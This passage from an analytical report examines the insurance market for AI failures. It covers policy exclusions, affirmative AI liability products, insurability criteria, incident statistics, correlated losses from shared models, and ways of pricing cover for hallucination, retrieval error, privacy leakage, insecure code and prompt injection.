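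The volume of litigation also worries insurers. Insurance Journal cites a Gallagher study that found AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025. However, the largest category it mentions is patent infringement, at about 12%, so the increase does not measure harm from chatbots or agents.

Exclusions for architects and engineers have an even weaker basis. According to Leung and colleagues, some of these exclusions cite hallucination rates of 20–33% and 58–88% from Stanford research. Those rates appear to come from tests of older models on legal questions, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model gets a building specification wrong.

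Policyholders' main objection to AI exclusions is that many AI losses are ordinary losses that insurers have always covered. A customer hurt by a falling bookcase has the same injury whether an employee or a chatbot gave her the bad advice. Chubb seems to agree. Its guide *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* predicts that many AI incidents will resemble familiar claims for fraud, negligent advice or injury, and recommends treating AI as a "multiplier of existing insured perils". This is hard to reconcile with a broad exclusion, though Chubb may have filed one only for use with unusually risky customers.

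John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That seems exaggerated. Big "I" quotes a Bain & Company estimate that 95% of US companies already use generative AI, and presumably few of them have insurance that explicitly mentions it. Exclusions are more likely to affect businesses whose customers or lenders require proof of insurance.

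The exclusions may also help policyholders whose policies lack them. The law firm Lathrop GPM suggests that because insurers are rushing to add exclusions, policies without them may cover AI losses. An insurer could reply that it was only clarifying its existing position.

### Insurance that names AI losses

Affirmative cover is insurance whose wording expressly includes a named AI-related loss. The products differ in what has to happen before the insurer pays.

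| Product | Structure | Trigger, as publicly described |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Liability policy | An AI system doesn't perform as intended, for example by hallucinating, and this leads to damages |
| AIUC | Liability policy for agents | An agent hallucinates, infringes intellectual property or leaks data |
| Testudo | Liability policy | AI output causes a third party financial loss, injury or property damage, defames someone, infringes intellectual property or discloses protected data |
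| Munich Re aiSure | Performance guarantee | An AI system performs below the level its seller promised |
| Coalition | Part of a cyber policy | A security event involves AI, or a fraudster sends payment instructions through a deepfake |

Armilla launched its policy in April 2025 with backing from Lloyd's insurers and raised the limit to $25 million in January 2026. The policy covers legal costs as well as liabilities, according to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*. Buyers have to accept ongoing checks on the quality of their models.

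AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, advertises up to $50 million in coverage. Fortune (2025) describes its plan to combine insurance with a technical standard and audits, much as car insurers developed crash tests. AIUC would lose money by insuring badly built agents, which gives it a reason to make the audits strict. But it also needs customers and sells all three products, so its certificates aren't fully independent.

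Testudo began selling cover in January 2026 to mid-sized and large companies that use other firms' AI, for instance in customer service. At launch it declined to insure firms that build and sell AI products, because their technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies should already cover them. According to Fenwick, some insurers are now narrowing those policies too.

Testudo's policy is claims-made, so it pays for claims made while it is in force. If a model writes unsafe code for a shop in 2026 and customers sue over a breach in 2028, a policy that lapsed in 2027 would pay nothing. The shop would need a claims-made policy in force in 2028 that covers mistakes made as far back as 2026.

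Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, instead backs a software company's promise about how well its AI product will perform. Suppose a company promises the furniture shop that its search tool will find the right passage for at least 90% of a fixed set of questions. If the rate drops to 84%, the company owes the shop an agreed sum. The shop doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or wait for a customer to sue. However, the sum may be much more or less than the shop lost. The guarantee also requires an agreed measure of performance, which is easier to find for a search tool than for everything a chatbot might say. Munich Re limits its exposure by setting a maximum for each guarantee and charging according to use.

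Coalition added AI-related events to its cyber cover in 2024 and included them in its basic policy in 2025, according to Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*. It also sells a separate endorsement that helps a company respond to deepfakes of its staff. That endorsement doesn't necessarily reimburse money that an employee sends to the impostor. Coverage for that loss may depend on the wording of the company's crime policy.

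The new products don't fully replace what the exclusions remove. Rosanes reports that in August 2026 no admitted (state-licensed) insurer offered a replacement. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber risks. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March, so Rosanes's claim may hold only for some trades or states. Several other AI products come from unlicensed "surplus lines" insurers, whose customers usually have less protection if the insurer fails.

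### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed public map of this market as it stood in May 2026. They compared 55 threats, such as hallucination and prompt injection, with 14 affirmative products, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently assigned a code to each of the 1,430 combinations.

| Code | Meaning | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
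|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public material names the threat or describes it broadly enough | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | The product neither expressly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | The wording expressly removes it | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No position | The threat doesn't apply, or there is too little public evidence | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The study coded insurers' public statements, not the contracts they sign, so it does not show that insurance covers more than half of AI risks. A product page that named hallucination counted as affirmative cover, even though an exclusion or a low limit in the actual policy might defeat a claim. The study calls its affirmative count an upper bound and predicts that a review of signed policies would find far fewer cases of affirmative cover.

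The percentages also depend on which products the researchers included. A small start-up's policy gets one column, and so do Verisk's exclusions, which could end up on policies across the country. Verisk's column has only three exclusions because the researchers counted only threats that the wording directly captured. Berkley's absolute form has 39. Verisk's total would be much higher under a broad reading of "arising out of".

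The map is more useful for individual threats. Eight products claim to cover hallucination, and eight claim to cover the disclosure of sensitive information. None claims to cover employees' use of unapproved AI tools, and several exclusions mention it by name. If the furniture shop's manager pastes customer complaints into a free chatbot, the shop would have to rely on an older policy for coverage.

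### Few known claims

There appears to be no public report of an insurer paying or refusing a claim under any of these AI products. Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote, and Munich Re doesn't publish separate loss figures for aiSure.

The exclusions are also untested. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal in July that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret them. She expects the first disputes to involve directors and officers (D&O) and errors and omissions (E&O) policies, where companies have already faced lawsuits over what they told shareholders about AI.

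In a follow-up study, Leung and colleagues compared the 55 threats with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, a gradual decline in performance as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent threat, yet only three products claimed to cover it. This mismatch doesn't prove that insurers are covering the wrong things, because a slow decline in accuracy can be expensive but rarely makes the news.

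A deployer can try to clarify its coverage before a dispute reaches court. Jones Day recommends negotiating at renewal to remove phrases such as "arising out of", or to add an exception for incidental use of AI. The furniture shop could ask its insurer to confirm in the policy that it covers injuries caused by the assistant's advice. If the insurer refuses, the shop knows before anyone is injured that it should stop the assistant from answering questions about wall brackets.

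## How insurable each failure is

Before an insurer agrees to cover injuries from the assistant's advice, it has to estimate how often they will happen and what they will cost. It also has to consider whether one fault could injure the customers of a thousand other shops in the same week. Insurers often judge new risks by criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. (A reinsurer insures other insurers.)

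### Six criteria

Leung and colleagues condense Berliner's list to six criteria:

1. Chance: losses are accidental, and nobody can predict when one will happen.
2. Assessability: the insurer can estimate how likely a loss is and how much it will cost.
3. Independence: one policyholder's loss doesn't make another's more likely.
4. Limited size: the insurer can afford the largest possible loss.
5. Workable premium: the price covers the insurer's costs, and customers will pay it.
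6. No intent: the policyholder doesn't cause the loss on purpose or grow careless because it has insurance.

They rated hallucination on all six criteria. For prompt injection, the closest rating is for Willison's three conditions for data theft. They didn't rate privacy leakage separately, but they included the disclosure of sensitive information in a group of risks that substantially meet every criterion. The last two rows of the table are inferences from how those failures arise.

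| Failure | Chance | Assessable | Independent | Limited size | Workable premium | No intent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published rating |
| Prompt injection | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Published, for the three conditions |
| Privacy leakage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Published, for the group |
| Retrieval error | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inferred |
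| Insecure code | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Inferred |

A retrieval error is an accident if the search misses a page, but less clearly so if the furniture shop knew its old returns page was still online. The shop can measure the error rate on its own documents, which other companies don't use. Insecure code is harder to assess because a claim may come years after a model wrote the flawed code. The same flawed package can also end up in many companies' software.

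Some of the published ratings look generous. Leung and colleagues say the risks in their top group can be priced because several insurers quote for them, but an insurer can quote a price without knowing whether it is high enough. They also rate prompt injection losses as independent, although one attacker can send the same malicious email to every company that uses a particular assistant.

Employees' use of unapproved AI tools is rated as failing the intent criterion, which seems too harsh. A manager who pastes customer complaints into a free chatbot doesn't intend to leak them, and insurers routinely cover employees' carelessness.

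### A harsher verdict on AI as a whole

The Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies, published a less favourable assessment in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025). The report applied nine criteria to generative AI as a single risk. By CSIS's count, generative AI violated three, had difficulty with five and passed one. CSIS lists the three violations twice. Both lists include maximum loss and information asymmetry, but the third item is loss frequency in one and average loss in the other. Jia and colleagues call such ratings subjective.

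The two assessments differ partly because "generative AI" covers everything from a wrong returns deadline to a failed medical system. To show how widely losses vary, CSIS compares the C$812 that Air Canada paid with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and attributes both to a system that confidently generates false content. But copyright infringement is a different failure, so the comparison supports pricing the failures separately more than it supports calling all of them uninsurable.

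Information asymmetry means that the policyholder knows more about its risk than the insurer does. It isn't a separate criterion among the six, which is a weakness because CSIS considers it the most fundamental problem. Suppose careful shops lose an average of £200 a year to AI errors and careless ones lose £1,800. With equal numbers of each, an insurer that can't tell them apart must charge each shop £1,000 a year to break even. If the careful shops won't pay that, the insurer loses an average of £800 a year on each remaining policy.

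There is some evidence that this could happen. In a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance, Jia and colleagues found that demand was higher among businesses with greater exposure and more serious past AI failures. A 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey, cited by CSIS, found that insurers collect little data on customers' AI use when deciding whether to cover them.

### Are failures becoming rarer?

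The fall of about 80% in incidents per use that Trout and colleagues found from 2023 to 2025 comes from growth of about 100% a year in incidents and about 350% in usage. Growth of 100% doubles a number, and growth of 350% multiplies it by 4.5. Over two years, incidents per use therefore changed by a factor of

2² / 4.5² = 4 / 20.25 ≈ 0.20

If they leave out any one of their data series, the fall is between 69% and 89%.

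How fast incidents grew depends heavily on the measure. Entries in the public AI Incident Database a little more than doubled over the two years, a rise of nearly 50% a year. That is close to the broker WTW's estimate for 2022 to 2024, reported in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026). Lawsuits roughly tripled. The combined index nearly quadrupled, largely because it includes OpenAI's figures on harmful content. Without them, it rose to 2.54 times its 2023 level.

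Trout and colleagues warn that a company that invests more in detection will find more violations even if users do no more harm, so the true fall could be larger than 80%. But reasoning models use many more tokens per answer, which inflates the usage index and could make the fall look larger than it was. When the researchers compared OpenAI's harmful-content figures with the number of ChatGPT messages, the rate fell by only 12.5% from 2024 to 2025.

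Claims per customer can rise even when incidents per use fall sharply, because customers may use AI more. If the furniture shop followed the average trend, its assistant would handle 19 times as many questions as in 2023 and have nearly four times as many incidents. Trout and colleagues sensibly recommend basing premiums on a customer's AI use, as well as on its revenue or number of employees.

The incident rate also doesn't measure the size of losses. If incidents per use fall by 80% but the average loss rises more than fivefold, the insurer's cost per use goes up. Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses are growing, from Air Canada's refund to Wolf River's claim for tens of millions of dollars and several lawsuits over deaths. This is weak evidence, because no court has awarded the larger sums. The largest loss among 400 incidents will also usually exceed the largest among 100,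 even if the typical incident is no worse. The trend is still plausible, because companies now let models do more consequential work.

Trout's employer, the AI insurance company AIUC, produced the incident analysis. Both findings suit its business because a falling incident rate makes agents look insurable and larger losses give companies a reason to buy cover. However, AIUC describes the analysis's weaknesses in unusual detail, including one combination of data in which the incident rate rises sharply.

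### Why incident counts are not claim rates

Public incidents are a poor guide to which risks insurers should cover. *Coverage Without Casualties?* (Leung et al.) compares insurance products with 3,054 incidents. It measures how common and severe reported incidents are, but not how often policyholders claim or what those claims cost.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that 61% were misuse and 27% were unreliable output. It attributes its low count of model drift incidents to companies keeping internal failures to themselves, so drift may simply go unreported. MIT, which uses a language model to classify reports from the same database, also cautions that reporting is voluntary. Malicious actors account for the most incidents in MIT's totals too. Both sets of totals include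 incidents that would not lead to a claim with a shop's insurer, such as a person using AI to harass a stranger.

Publicity can also distort the apparent timing of a rise in incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined 296 deepfake incidents. The raw count surged in 2023, but after an adjustment for media attention and tool availability, the turning point came in March 2022. Tool availability stands in for exposure because no regulator counts deepfake incidents per unit of use.

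An incident also becomes a claim only if a policyholder loses enough money and its policy covers the loss. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant gives 100,000 answers a year, of which 1% are wrong. If customers rely on 5% of the wrong answers and each of those costs the shop £100, the shop loses £5,000 across 50 incidents. If its policy makes it bear the first £2,500 of every claim, the insurer pays nothing when each loss is a separate claim. But if all 50 losses came from the same outdated page and the policy treats them as one claim, the insurer pays £2,500. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies specify when related losses count as one claim.

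Chubb expects many AI incidents to arrive as ordinary claims. If they do, insurers' own records won't automatically fill the gap. An insurer that records the bookcase accident only as an injury won't learn how often chatbots give dangerous advice.

### One fault, a thousand claims

If an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss, its expected total loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million a year, whether or not the losses are independent. Independence does affect the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically lies from its average.

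If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3 million, so losses in most years total between $7 million and $13 million. If one model fault makes all the losses happen together or not at all, the standard deviation is $1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $100 million. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. At $12 million a year in premiums, collecting that much takes about 83 years.

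Even a small shared risk makes a large difference. In the middle column below, a fault that hits every policyholder has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year but accounts for a tenth of the expected losses.

| | Independent losses | A tenth from a shared fault | All from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total, 1,000 policies | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation, 1,000 policies | $3 million | $31 million | $100 million |
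| Expected total, 10,000 policies | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation, 10,000 policies | $10 million | $313 million | $995 million |

Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's results steadier. With independent losses, the standard deviation falls from about 31% of the expected total to 10% as the insurer grows from 1,000 policies to 10,000. With a shared fault it hardly falls at all. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give the general formula. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy (the square of its standard deviation) approaches

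q(1 − q)(S − I)²

Here q is the chance of the shared fault, S is the average loss per policy when it happens, and I is the average loss when it doesn't. The number of policies doesn't appear in the formula, so selling more of them can't remove this risk.

Three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments of large models, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung and colleagues judge that this concentration fails the insurability criteria of independence, limited size and workable premium. They contrast it with a hurricane, which insurers can define by name and measure by wind speed. A faulty model update has no such measure and could affect customers on every continent.

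The all-or-nothing case is extreme, because a fault in a model rarely harms every company that uses it. If an update made a model more likely to invent refund rules, a shop that prints the relevant sentence from its policy under each answer would probably lose less than one that doesn't. Using several providers also helps, though their models make some of the same mistakes. In Churilov's test, all five models invented some of the same package names.

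For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the model provider. This protects the insurer but leaves the shop without cover for a fault that it can't prevent and probably can't recover losses for under the provider's contract. The exclusion is also difficult to apply, because the insurer would need logs that show whether the provider's model or the shop's own instructions caused the error.

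Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such a loss across many insurers. They consider several alternatives, including pools in which companies insure one another, a government guarantee, and a catastrophe bond, which pays investors interest but loses them their money if a specified event occurs. Nobody has agreed on what that event would be for AI. A six-hour outage might cost a provider's customers little, while a subtle error could cost them a great deal without any outage.

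### Pricing without a claims history

Insurers can't yet set premiums for AI agents from past claims because there are hardly any. Trout and colleagues propose starting with tests of the customer's system and records of its use, then adjusting the premium for safeguards and industry and adding a charge for accumulation. They point out that insurers of nuclear power stations also once had little data, yet put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, which a later study found roughly right. A government report from the same period had estimated 1 in 20,000. However, a reactor operates for decades, while a provider may replace a model within months.

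Test results can be misleading even when the model stays the same. In the furniture shop example, a 1% error rate led to £5,000 of losses a year. If the model made errors on 1% of test questions but 3% of real customers' questions, the losses would be £15,000. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that current AI evaluations "were not designed for underwriting", according to Insurance Thought Leadership.

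Xu and colleagues tried to price insurance for agents from simulated losses. For each job an agent does for a customer, their method scores every logged action by how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect and several other features. An action that only reads data scores zero because there is nothing to reverse. The method then estimates the insurer's loss from the score, the value of the customer's data and the terms of the policy. The premium is based on this estimate, plus a charge for the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

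In a simulated set of customers, this reduced the average pricing error per job to $569, from $17,700 when every customer of a product was charged the same price. Under that flat price, low-risk customers paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per job, while some financial companies paid up to $55,000 too little.

These results are less impressive than they look because Xu and colleagues used their own rules to generate both the simulated losses and the information used to price them. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 loss estimates they reviewed, which shows that the rules are plausible but not that the amounts match real claims. On 5,000 real coding jobs, the score was only modestly better than chance at picking out risky ones. Given a failed job and a successful one, it would rank the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

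The scores may be more useful for preventing losses than for setting premiums, because reviewing an action can stop a database from being deleted, while an accurate premium only helps the insurer pay for the loss. When Xu and colleagues used the scores to choose which actions to review or run in a sandbox, the estimated average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72% on 1,000 real logs.

### Ranking the failures

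This ranking runs from the most to the least insurable. It is a judgement, since no public claims data can settle the order.

| Rank | Failure | Frequency | Severity | Correlation between companies | Ease of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieval error | High, but measurable | Usually small | Low | Good, with logs |
| 2 | Hallucination | High, but varies with the questions | Usually small, sometimes large | Medium | Good for the answer, harder for reliance |
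| 3 | Privacy leakage | Lower | Grows with the number of records | Medium | Fairly good |
| 4 | Insecure code | Many flaws, few known claims | Often as large as a data breach | Medium to high | Poor |
| 5 | Prompt injection | Unknown outside tests | Depends on the agent's permissions | High | Poor |

Retrieval errors are the easiest to insure because a company can test its search on its own documents, and its outdated pages rarely affect other companies. If it keeps the retrieved text, an investigator can see whether the search found the wrong page. Hallucination is a close second because the error rate is harder to predict when customers can ask about anything, and companies that use the same model share some of its errors. Hallucinations can also defame or injure people, so a few losses may be far larger than a refund.

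Privacy leakage ranks in the middle for insurability. Leaks are costly, but insurers can estimate much of the cost from the number of people affected and the type of data. Insecure code can cause the same kind of breach, but an investigator also has to find out who or what wrote the faulty line, perhaps years later. Prompt injection is the hardest to insure because attackers adapt to defences, the same attack can work against many companies, and the victims may never learn why their data leaked.

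An insurer that cares most about claims history would rank privacy leakage as the most insurable failure. Cyber insurers have paid for data breaches for many years, and Trout and colleagues put the worldwide market at about $16 billion in annual premiums. Nobody has comparable experience with claims over hallucinations. This is a strong argument, but cover for breaches is still incomplete. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance pays only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach.

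Many companies have the least need for insurance against the two failures at the top. The furniture shop can pay for fifty small refunds itself, and an insurer's administrative costs might exceed the refunds. A large leak could bankrupt the shop, so cover for privacy leakage would be worth more to it, even if the price were less certain.

Prompt injection is also arguably more insurable than insecure code, because an insurer can't inspect every line of a customer's software but can check what an agent has permission to do. Leung and colleagues recommend making limits on those permissions a condition of cover. If the shop's assistant can't access customer records or send anything out, and its software issues at most 100 store credits a day, each worth £20, a successful injection can cost no more than £2,000 a day. The insurer can then limit its loss without knowing how often attacks succeed.
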